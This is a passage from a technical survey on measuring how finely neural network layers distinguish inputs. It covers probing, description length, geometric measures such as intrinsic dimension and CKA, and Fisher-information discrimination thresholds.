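H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the state, and I(T;R) is the information that the state carries about it. KL, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. With 64 equally likely values, H(T) is 6 bits. If the loss is 4 bits, the state carries 2 bits plus KL. The total could be 2 bits, if no probe could do better, or all 6, if the probe is bad at this task. Calculating KL requires knowing the best possible predictions, so the loss alone gives only a minimum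 for I(T;R).

Lee and colleagues describe a case in which the failure clearly came from the probe. Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer trained on records of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. That information, together with whose turn it is, determines the disc's colour. But the link between owner and colour flips with every move, and a linear probe can't adjust its reading to match.

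The survey also cites language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A probe for a single scale from Monday to Sunday flattens the circle onto a line, where days from opposite sides of the circle can land together. The investigator would conclude that the layer doesn't distinguish those days, even though it represents them as far apart.

### Whether the layer or the probe did the work

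A probe's success on new inputs proves that the hidden state carries information about the property, because KL divergence can't be negative. But it doesn't show what form that information takes. The hidden state might only identify the current word, and the probe might itself learn the parts of speech from its training data, such as that "table" is usually a noun.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and each occurrence of the word kept that tag whatever the sentence. Nothing about grammar helps with these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, they found:

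| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the random one, so its extra capacity went mostly into memorising. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, didn't help, and the 1,000-unit probe still learned 93.4% of the random tags. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe learned random rules slightly better than real grammar (93.0% against 92.3%).

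Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because word identity is easier to read there.

All this assumes that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption in *Probing via Prompting* by resetting all the weights of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, to random values. The reset should not have affected accuracy if the assumption were correct, but accuracy on the random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden units and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one. The trained model's hidden states evidently made the random tags easier to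 learn.

Their own method, which prompts the model using a trained prefix, scored even higher on random tags (74.5%), making it the least selective of the three by the control-task standard. But it was the most selective when judged on a model with random weights. There it identified real parts of speech only 13.1% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while the other two probes still reached 47.9% and 38.8%.

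The objection seems right, and the injectivity results explain why. Zhu and Rudzicz show that the gap between the two losses approximates the information about the real property, but their derivation assumes that the random tags are independent of the hidden state. The word determines the tag, and the state nearly always identifies the word, so the two are not independent. The state then carries complete information about the random tags, and the control task measures how easily a probe can read it, which depends on the layer's resolution for words. Hewitt and Liang's ELMo results support this. Their probe scored 75.7% on the random tags with an untrained network that kept ELMo's trained word vectors, compared with 71.2% with the trained first layer. Li and colleagues randomised the word vectors too, which is probably why their figures fell instead.

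Another kind of control randomises the hidden states and keeps the real labels. Zhu and Rudzicz compared the two kinds across more than 10,000 probe settings and found rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16 in the three languages they tested, although they report that the two "highly agree" about which probes are good. A probe's result on one control is therefore a poor guide to its result on the other.

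### How many bits the labels take

Another remedy is to measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover every label.

In their online version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use the predictions to compress the next batch. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue with larger batches until Bob has every label.

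Counting the bits needed to encode the labels distinguishes probes that end up equally accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe that has learned the task gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, so each label then takes about 0.152 bits. If the probe needs 100 labels to learn, at one bit each, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it has to memorise 500 labels first, the total is about 576 bits.

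Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with this measure, using a larger probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second with one random seed and lower accuracy with another, but the difference in bits was clear with both. A different version of the measure, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar figures.

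For real parts of speech, the first layer does better on description length, whereas the second does better on selectivity. The disagreement comes from the subtraction used to calculate selectivity, not from the switch from accuracy to bits. Subtracting the real from the random figures in bits also puts the second layer ahead, by 602 to 419. The subtraction raises the second layer's score because individual words are harder to read from that layer. This may be desirable in a layer meant to represent grammar, but it is a loss of resolution for words. An investigator who wants to know how finely a layer separates parts of speech should use the unsubtracted figure.

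Description length still depends on the amount of data. As the dataset grows, the early labels account for a smaller share of the total bits, and the average number of bits per label approaches the trained probe's ordinary loss. The description lengths of two layers are comparable only when they are measured on the same dataset with the same kind of probe.

### Usable information

Usable information builds the limit on the reader into the definition. One chooses a family of readers V, such as all linear probes, and defines

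I_V = H(T) − (the lowest loss that any reader in V can reach)

By Zhu and Rudzicz's equation, this is the ordinary information I(T;R) minus the shortfall of the best reader in the family. If the best linear probe has a loss of 4 bits on the 64 values, the linearly usable information is 2 bits. A reader outside the family might extract more, but that would be a different quantity. The definition gives the decoding view the upper limit on resolution that it needs, but every figure depends on the chosen family of readers. In practice, training may not find the best reader in the family, so a measured figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

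Computation can't add information about a network's input, but it can make that information easier to read, so usable information can rise from one layer to the next. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to identify the speaker from one short frame of sound in wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 transformer layers. The probes' accuracy, averaged equally over speakers, was 70.4% at the third layer, 45.7% at the sixth and 94.5% at the twelfth. Part of the later rise may come from attention, which can bring clues from the rest of the recording into each frame. But the drop to 45.7% doesn't mean that the network had lost the information about the speaker, since the later layers are computed only from the middle layers' states.

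### How many examples a comparison needs

A probe's score also varies with the sample. If the 50% accuracy in the Fano example came from 1,000 test inputs, its margin of error is about 3 points, which puts the minimum information between 1.8 and 2.2 bits. Using too few training examples adds another error that is harder to estimate.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to choose the number of training examples for a comparison, for example between two layers. The investigator runs a small pilot study and notes the difference between the two scores. They then look for a sample size at which each score should lie within half that difference of the best its kind of probe could achieve, so that the order can't reverse. For accuracy, the formula for the possible error is

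√(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of training examples, |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce, and δ is the accepted risk that the error is larger. Subtracting a control score doubles the possible error and so requires four times as many examples.

Zhu and colleagues miscalculate |F| in their worked example. The probe has 4,097 weights, each of which can take 2³² values, so |F| should be 2³² raised to the power 4,097, but they multiply 2³² by 4,097. With 65,536 examples, they get a possible error of 0.039. The correct count gives about 1.7, which guarantees nothing because accuracy only runs from 0 to 1. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 73 million examples rather than the 40,000 they report.

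Their experiments are more useful than the formula. They repeatedly sampled from the results of probes for properties such as verb tense and checked how often a standard statistical test detected the difference between two probes. With the recommended sample sizes, the test detected it more than 80% of the time, so the recommendation may be a reasonable rule of thumb for similar tasks.

### Predicting the hidden state from its properties

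Even with a good probe and enough data, the scores for two properties are hard to compare. Shen and colleagues' probes of wav2vec2 identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and speech sounds with 70.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, so these figures don't show which property influences the hidden state more.

Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from known properties: the acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, words and syntax. They then remove one property, refit the regression, and measure how much less of the variation in the hidden states it explains. Because the other properties stay in the regression, the drop measures only what the removed property explains and the others can't.

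In the basic model, removing the speaker from the regression reduced the explained variation less than removing either the acoustics or the speech sounds, although speakers were easier to decode. The contrast was greater in a version fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, the regression explained nearly all the variation with the speaker included and almost none without it. Removing the speech sounds made little difference in those layers, although an ordinary probe could still decode them well above chance.

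The two results are compatible because a probe can read even a small difference perfectly. Suppose a hidden state has two components, one that varies by ±10 with the speaker and another that varies by ±0.1 with the speech sound. Without noise, a linear probe reads both perfectly, but the sound accounts for only 0.01% of the variation. The encoding probe measures how much of a hidden state's variation a property accounts for, not how finely the layer resolves that property.

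The shares also depend on how the investigator describes each property. When Shen and colleagues compressed their description of the words from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution fell to about 57% of the original. They therefore trust comparisons of the same property across models more than rankings of different properties within one model. Because the method finds only statistical association, it can't show what the model does with any of these properties.

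### From the hidden state to the answer

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, used probes to follow information from the hidden states to a model's output. They tested three models that take both images and text, with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Each model gave one-word answers to questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" The researchers then trained linear probes to read details of the scene from either the hidden states or the logits, which are the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. They kept all versions of an image, including blurred and noisy ones, in the same data split so that no probe could succeed by memorising scenes from its training data.

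For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results included:

| What the probe reads | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Average error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| As many logits as the model has layers | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

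The top two logits are in practice those for "yes" and "no", and they carry almost no information about the scene beyond the answer. With a few dozen more logits, the probe reads colour about as well as it does from the hidden state. Colour is an easy test because the question often names it. But Fedzechkina and colleagues also analysed separately the cases where the question didn't mention a property, and the probes still read it well above chance, though less accurately. The count of other objects is a better guide to resolution, since it is graded and the question is never about it. Information about the count is coarser at the output but still present.

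They also looked at an intermediate stage with a tuned lens, which translates each layer's hidden state into a provisional prediction of the next token. The scores for "yes" and "no" across all the layers gave a colour accuracy of 62% and an average counting error of 1.13. The same number of final logits gave 85% and 1.27. So the final logits contained more information about the object in the question and slightly less about the rest of the scene.

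The study overstates its results in two places. It describes the top two logits as enough to identify the type of image noise with high accuracy, but the scores were 37% to 51%, where guessing would give 33%. It also describes the properties of the other objects as nearly perfectly readable from the hidden states, but probes for the yes-or-no properties scored between 56% and 87%, where guessing would give 50%.

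The practical concern is privacy, because many commercial services show users the top 20 logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid all but those 20 for each answer, colour accuracy for Qwen dropped to between 37% and 48%, depending on how many different tokens they tracked across the dataset. This was still at least three times chance. On two of the tasks, about 100 queries were enough to train a probe that beat guessing, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000 queries.

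## The view that resolution shows in the geometry of hidden states

A probe needs labelled examples and finds only the property it was trained to find. Most geometric measures need neither labels nor training, so their results don't depend on how well a probe learned. An investigator runs a set of inputs through the network, treats each hidden state as a point in a space with one axis per component, and examines how far apart the points are, whether they cluster, and how many directions they vary in. These measures also change with depth in similar ways across quite different networks, which suggests that they reflect something real about what layers do.

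The difficulty is that most of them ignore the size of the differences between states, and resolution is about size.

### Distance and class separation

The Euclidean distance between two hidden states is the square root of the summed squared differences between their components. Small differences add up, so two states with 4,096 components that differ by 0.01 in each are 0.64 apart. Since the scale of a layer's hidden states is arbitrary, one has to compare a distance with something else, such as the typical length of that layer's hidden-state vectors or the distances between other pairs.

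The Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV) compares distances within classes to distances between them. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, first standardise each of the D components of the hidden states to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ½. Then they compute

GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √D

The GDV requires class labels but still no trained reader. Randomly shuffled labels give a GDV of about 0. Schilling and colleagues describe −1 as perfect separation, but the GDV can reach −1 only when there are two classes. Standardising fixes the average squared distance over all pairs of inputs. With more classes, a larger share of those pairs lie in different classes, so the average distance between classes can't be as large. For ten classes of equal size, the GDV can't go below about −0.75, even if every class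 has shrunk to a point.

In fully connected networks with 15 hidden layers, the GDV fell quickly over about five layers and then levelled off or fell more slowly. By then it had reached about −0.4 for handwritten digits and −0.3 for pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it did not improve over the first five layers and then reached only about −0.1. Networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers followed nearly the same curve on these photographs up to their final layers. The GDV also fell over about 30 layers in a deep belief network trained on digits without labels. Song and colleagues had found that the number of distinct states falls with depth in a network of this kind. Together, these results suggest that the layers merge images while separating the classes.

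Schilling and colleagues prefer the GDV to a probe's accuracy partly because they think adding a classifier to a hidden layer disturbs the network. It does so only if training the classifier also changes the layers below, and the usual probes don't change them. A more serious problem for measuring resolution is that the best possible GDV requires all distances within a class to be zero. A layer with that score separates threes from eights perfectly but doesn't distinguish one three from another.

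### Counting directions

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the states locally vary. States along a wire have dimension 1, even if the wire bends, and states on a crumpled sheet have dimension 2. The usual estimator, the two-nearest-neighbour method, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

On a surface of dimension d, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the chance that r₂ is more than t times r₁ is therefore t⁻ᵈ. In high dimensions, a slightly larger ball holds many more points, so the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. Half of the ratios exceed 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and only 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimate that best fits N observed ratios is

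d = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

with natural logarithms. Four points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, for example, give 4/1.38, or about 2.9. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, notes that the method gives values that are too low on artificial data of known dimension.

The estimated dimension also depends on scale, because noise can hide the true dimension at very short distances and curvature can distort the estimate at long ones. A later version of the method therefore compares the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours, and researchers look for a range of k where the estimate is stable.

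The participation ratio counts directions differently. One finds the perpendicular directions along which the states vary and the variance λᵢ along each, and computes

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio is 2 for two directions with equal variance and 1.22 for two directions with variances of 9 and 1. The measure is linear, so it counts every direction the whole set of states occupies, even those it occupies only because it curves. For example, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2.

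Matrix entropy is a closely related measure. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) take the matrix of inner products between all pairs of states and divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares pᵢ. They usually then compute −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. An alternative version, −log Σ pᵢ², is the logarithm of a participation ratio computed without first subtracting the average state. High entropy means that the states spread over many directions, but a single long vector can dominate the result. For 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length, the entropy corresponds to 100 directions. If one of them becomes 100 times longer, the entropy corresponds to only about 1.1 directions, although the distances between the other 99 haven't changed.

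### The rise and fall in image networks

The best-known result about dimension comes from *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019). In trained image classifiers, the dimension of a layer's hidden states was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in the layer. It rose over the earlier layers and then fell steadily towards the output. Classifiers with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer also tended to be more accurate on new images. Ansuini and colleagues did not find these results in untrained networks, in networks trained on random labels, or with a linear estimate of dimension. The pattern therefore seems to come from learning a real task and to involve curved structure.

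Later work extended the finding. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) reports that the highest dimension in any layer correlates strongly with the dimension of the images. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reports that the last layer's dimension fell steadily during training with ordinary labels, but with noisy labels it fell at first and then rose as the network overfitted.

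Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that early layers can't literally add directions, even though they seem to, while late layers can remove them. Their result covers layers that stretch distances by at most some fixed factor L. If 1,000 small balls of radius ε cover the states going into such a layer, 1,000 balls of radius Lε cover the states coming out. Dimension measures how fast the number of balls needed grows as the balls shrink. This growth is no faster for the states coming out than for those going in, so the true dimension can stay level or fall but never rise.

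Yet the estimates do rise. In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), ReLU units raised the measured dimension by a factor of 1.16 ± 0.19. ReLU never moves two states further apart, so it can't have raised the true dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) concludes that a rising estimate can reflect changed ratios between distances, as some differences expand more than others.

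Suppose that 1,000 states lie on a ribbon 100 units long and 0.01 wide. Neighbours are about 0.1 apart along the ribbon, which is much more than its width, so the estimated dimension is close to 1. If the next layer stretches the width to 10, neighbours lie in all directions and the estimate rises to about 2. The ribbon was already two-dimensional, but the layer enlarged differences that had been too small to detect with so few samples. This is of some interest for resolution, but the estimated dimension doesn't measure how large the differences were before or after.

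The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of inputs. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated it separately for images of single classes, it rose through the layers of several convolutional networks instead of rising and then falling. Such a large change suggests that the estimate doesn't describe the layer alone.

The strict definition of dimension doesn't help with language models. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so their hidden states form a finite set, which has dimension 0. Any estimate above 0 describes how the sampled states are arranged at the scale of the distances between neighbours.

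### A peak in language models

With that caveat, language models also show a regular pattern. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 components per hidden state. They used 20-word passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection, took the hidden state at the last token, and estimated the dimension from 10,000 passages at a time.

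The dimension was on the order of 10 throughout. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the output was usually smaller. Untrained models had no peak. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, the dimension grew and the peak sharpened as training went on.

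The peak coincided with a change in what probes could detect. Their accuracy at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense, and whether its events came in a plausible order was generally at or near its maximum during the peak. The accuracy of classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off during the peak. But accuracy on sentence length fell sharply from around the start of the peak, and probes for particular words also did much worse, partly recovering later. The dimension, a single number, therefore rose even though these layers distinguished only grammar and meaning more finely, and became coarser for length and wording.

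Shuffled text shows more clearly how dimension differs from resolution. When Cheng and colleagues put the words of each collection in random order, the dimension stayed low in every layer, but this doesn't mean the models confused the shuffled passages. Nikolaou and colleagues suspected from their inversion experiments that the states of random strings are further apart than those of ordinary sentences. If so, random text has a lower dimension than ordinary text but larger distances between its states.

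Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with how well each model predicted the text. The peak tended to start earlier in models that predicted better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the starting layer and the model's average surprisal (p = 0.01). The correlation for the peak's height was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09) and gives only weak support to the claim in their heading that better models have higher peaks. The 15 data points came from only five models.

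*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), an earlier study of image and protein transformers, instead found that information about meaning came together where the dimension was falling. It averaged the states over all tokens and tested for meaning by looking at nearest neighbours. Cheng and colleagues think these differences in method may explain part of the disagreement, and they leave open the question of when a high or low dimension helps.

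### A valley in the same place

Skean and colleagues found that matrix entropy dropped in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, and that larger Pythia models had deeper drops. They describe this as compression, which seems nearly the opposite of the expansion that Cheng and colleagues describe in the same part of the network.

Both results can be right because they come from different sets of states. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of passages, while the entropy that dropped was computed over the tokens within one passage. If a middle layer added a summary of the passage to every token position, the states within each passage would be nearly parallel, giving low entropy, but the summaries of different passages could still vary in many directions. The drop in entropy alone is therefore not evidence that the middle layers merge different passages.

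The middle layers did well at telling texts apart. Skean and colleagues used each layer's states as numerical summaries of texts in 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping them by topic. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. Most of the image transformers they tested instead kept improving up to the final layer. The exception was AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token. It had both the entropy valley and its best accuracy in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of training causes the pattern, which is plausible, though one image model is weak evidence.

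They also report strong relationships between their measures and task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. They used distance correlation, which detects any kind of dependence but has no sign, so it can't show whether the layers that perform better have higher or lower entropy. Any two quantities that change smoothly with depth will also tend to correlate.

### Dimension while a model chooses an answer

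Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, looked for a link between dimension and the point at which a model settles on an answer. They gave 28 models multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, cause and effect, sentiment and other topics, and estimated the dimension of the hidden states at the last token of each prompt. They read an answer from each layer by applying the model's final output step directly to that layer's state, then checked whether the correct option ranked first.

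The estimates were between 5 and 37, for models with 768 to 4,096 components per state. They typically rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell, and accuracy often jumped just after the peak. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as an early phase of abstraction followed by convergence towards a decision, but they say the evidence is only a correlation.

The peak was also mainly in the output of each layer's feed-forward block, which the block adds to the residual stream. The residual stream itself, which later layers take as input, changed more smoothly. The clearest peak is therefore in the size and shape of the updates, which doesn't imply a peak in the hidden states. In a separate arithmetic test, larger Pythia models began to answer correctly after the dimension of the residual stream reached a low point rather than a peak.

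Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the last layer's dimension predicts accuracy, as it did in image classifiers. Within the Llama family, a lower dimension tended to go with higher accuracy, but the strength of this correlation varied a lot between datasets. Among all models that did better than the baseline, the correlation disappeared.

### A long curve and a small square

None of these profiles answers how many inputs a layer separates at a given tolerance. Take a curve of length 100 that never comes back close to itself, and a square with sides of 5. Cut each into cells about as wide as the tolerance, and count the cells:

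| Tolerance | Curve (dimension 1) | Square (dimension 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

At a tolerance of 1, the curve has room for four times as many distinguishable states as the square, despite its lower dimension. The square has room for more only when the tolerance drops below 0.25. Each time the tolerance halves, the count doubles on the curve, adding one bit, and quadruples on the square, adding two. Dimension measures how quickly resolution improves as the tolerance shrinks, but calculating the resolution itself also requires the size of the set.

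The size of the region that hidden states fill can affect the number of cells more than its dimension does. A ten-dimensional cube with sides twice the tolerance contains 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, cells as wide as the tolerance, while a five-dimensional cube with sides ten times the tolerance contains 100,000. These counts assume that the inputs fill the space evenly, but real inputs cluster, which partly explains how binned measures behave.

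Estimates of dimension can't supply the missing size. If every state is multiplied by ten, r₁ and r₂ both grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same. The curve still has dimension 1, but at a tolerance of 1 it now has 1,000 cells instead of 100. Hadfield rightly lists this invariance to scale among the properties that any sensible estimator of dimension should have, but it also prevents dimension from measuring resolution.

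### Changing the geometry without changing the network's behaviour

Reporting distances alongside dimension does not fix this, because the scale of a layer's states is arbitrary, as the example of eight inputs on a line showed. In a ReLU network, each unit can even be rescaled separately. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change what the next layer computes.

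Such changes can also affect which states are neighbours. Suppose three inputs produce the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second is nearer to the first than the third is. If the first unit's factor is 10, the states become (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2), and now the third is nearer. One can also add a unit that reads anything at all from the layer below and has outgoing weights of zero. It has no effect on the output, but it is part of the hidden state and counts towards every distance. The geometric measures respond to these changes differently:

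| Measure | Every unit × 10 | One unit × 10 | Extra unit that nothing reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise distance | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| GDV | Same | Same | Can change |
| Estimated intrinsic dimension | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Participation ratio, matrix entropy | Same | Can change | Can change |

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden state is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. Q can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden states. Braun and colleagues show that the hidden states are even less constrained when some differences between inputs are irrelevant to the task, because the hidden layer can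 represent those differences in almost any way as long as the output weights cancel them. In one of their examples, the hidden states of a set of items form the outline of an elephant, and the network still solves its task perfectly.

They did something similar with a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Preserving the predicted classes is a looser condition than keeping the outputs identical, but the exact changes described above also scrambled the similarities between hidden states.

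An invertible Q can change the distances between hidden states, but a linear probe retrained after the change can undo Q and produce exactly the same outputs as before, at least when there is no noise and no penalty on large weights.

Geometry may still show resolution in trained networks, which need not have the strange distances that are possible in principle. Braun and colleagues found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights removes most of the freedom to vary the distances between hidden states. In their linear networks, the expected error under such noise grows with the squared size of the hidden states plus the squared size of the outgoing weights. If a hidden value of α feeds an outgoing weight of 1/α, that sum is 2 at α = 1 and about 100 at α = 10. The networks that minimise it all have the same distances between hidden states for a given task. Requiring robustness to input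 noise or accuracy on new data had no such effect. Training often favours small weights, so real networks may be closer to these minimal networks than to ones with strange distances, but an investigator who relies on this needs some evidence that it holds for the network in question.

Most current transformer language models normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size before each layer uses it, so multiplying everything that enters the stream by the same constant has practically no effect on what the layers compute. Dividing distances between hidden states by the typical vector length removes this arbitrary factor, but it doesn't show whether the next layer is sensitive to the directions in which two states differ. Measuring that sensitivity requires following small changes through the layer, which can be done with geometry based on the Jacobian.

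### Why similarity scores don't measure resolution

Researchers often compare layers with a similarity score such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute CKA, they run the same inputs through two layers, subtract each layer's average hidden state, and make a table for each layer of the inner products between all pairs of states. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The layers can have different widths, since both tables have one row and one column per input.

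CKA measures how similar two layers' hidden states are, so a high score is not evidence that either layer distinguishes inputs finely. Two layers that both fail to separate the same inputs can have a CKA of 1. CKA also doesn't depend on overall scale, so shrinking every hidden state to a thousandth of its size still gives a CKA of 1 with the original layer.

A layer may lose a distinction completely with almost no effect on its CKA with the layer before. In the earlier speech model example, one component of the hidden state varied by ±10 with the speaker and another by ±0.1 with the speech sound. If the next layer deletes the second component, no reader of that layer can tell the sounds apart. Yet if speaker and sound are uncorrelated, the CKA between the two layers is still 0.999999995, because the large differences between speakers account for almost all of the inner products.

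Similarity scores can also be low for layers that do the same job. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescaled units in trained image classifiers in ways that provably left their outputs unchanged, then compared the last hidden layer before and after. None of the eight scores that returned a value showed the two versions to be equivalent. Two older scores based on canonical correlation would have, because they are unaffected by any invertible linear change. Such a change can shrink one direction to a millionth of its former size, so those scores would also fail to show that a distinction had become far too small to survive rounding.

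## The view that resolution is a discrimination threshold

A person can tell two grey patches apart only if their brightness differs by enough. Perception researchers show the person many pairs with different gaps in brightness and find the smallest gap at which the person answers correctly at some fixed rate, such as 75%. This gap is the discrimination threshold. It suits the idea of resolution well because a lower threshold means finer resolution. It is also in the units of the input, such as brightness or degrees of rotation, which are easier to interpret than distances between hidden states.

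To apply this to a layer, one imagines an ideal observer who sees only the hidden state, with random noise added, and makes the best possible use of it. The layer's threshold is the smallest input change that this observer can reliably detect. Without the noise, the observer would detect even the smallest change in the hidden state, and the threshold view would be the same as exact distinctness.

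### From a rate of change to a threshold

Suppose a single number s describes the stimulus and the layer has two units. As s increases, the first unit's activation rises at a rate of 3 and the second's at a rate of 4. These rates make up the layer's Jacobian, J. In general, J has a row for each component of the hidden state and a column for each component of the input, so here it is a single column containing 3 and 4.

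A small input change δ moves the hidden state by about Jδ. If s changes by 0.1, the two units change by 0.3 and 0.4, and the state moves a distance of 0.5. The squared distance is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which expresses distances between hidden states in the input's coordinates. Here it is the single number 3² + 4² = 25, so the hidden state moves √25 = 5 times as far as the stimulus.

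Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to each unit independently. The Fisher information is then

F = JᵀJ/σ²

With σ = 0.5, the example gives F = 25/0.25 = 100. If the noise varies between units or is correlated across them, the formula becomes F = JᵀΣ⁻¹J, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

The detectability of the change, d-prime, follows from

d′² = δᵀFδ

When the stimulus is described by one number, this is d′ = |δ|√F, so a change of 0.1 has a d′ of 0.1 × 10 = 1. This equals the distance the state moved divided by the noise, 0.5/0.5. When d′ is 1, an observer who sees one noisy response to each of two stimuli and has to say which is which is right about 76% of the time. If the criterion is a d′ of 1, the threshold is 1/√F, or 0.1. Doubling the noise reduces F to 25, which halves the d′ of the same change to 0.5 and doubles the threshold to 0.2.

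The Fisher information F also limits how precisely a probe can estimate s from the noisy state. If the probe is unbiased, the standard deviation of its errors can't be less than 1/√F, which is 0.1 in the example. A probe's score gives only a lower bound on how finely a layer distinguishes inputs, while F gives an upper bound that holds only for the assumed noise.

One can also count the threshold-sized steps in a range of stimuli by adding up √F across it. If F stays at 100 while s goes from 0 to 5 centimetres, there are 50 steps. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that the Fisher information depends on how one describes the stimulus. Measured in millimetres, s would run from 0 to 50 and F would be 1 instead of 100, but there would still be 50 steps.

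Discrimination thresholds concern small changes, and a layer can detect every small change in a stimulus while confusing some stimuli that are far apart. Suppose the hidden state goes around a circle twice as the stimulus moves from one end of its range to the other. The Fisher information can be high throughout, but every state from the first lap occurs again on the second, so pairs of very different stimuli produce the same state.

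### Testing a model's thresholds on people

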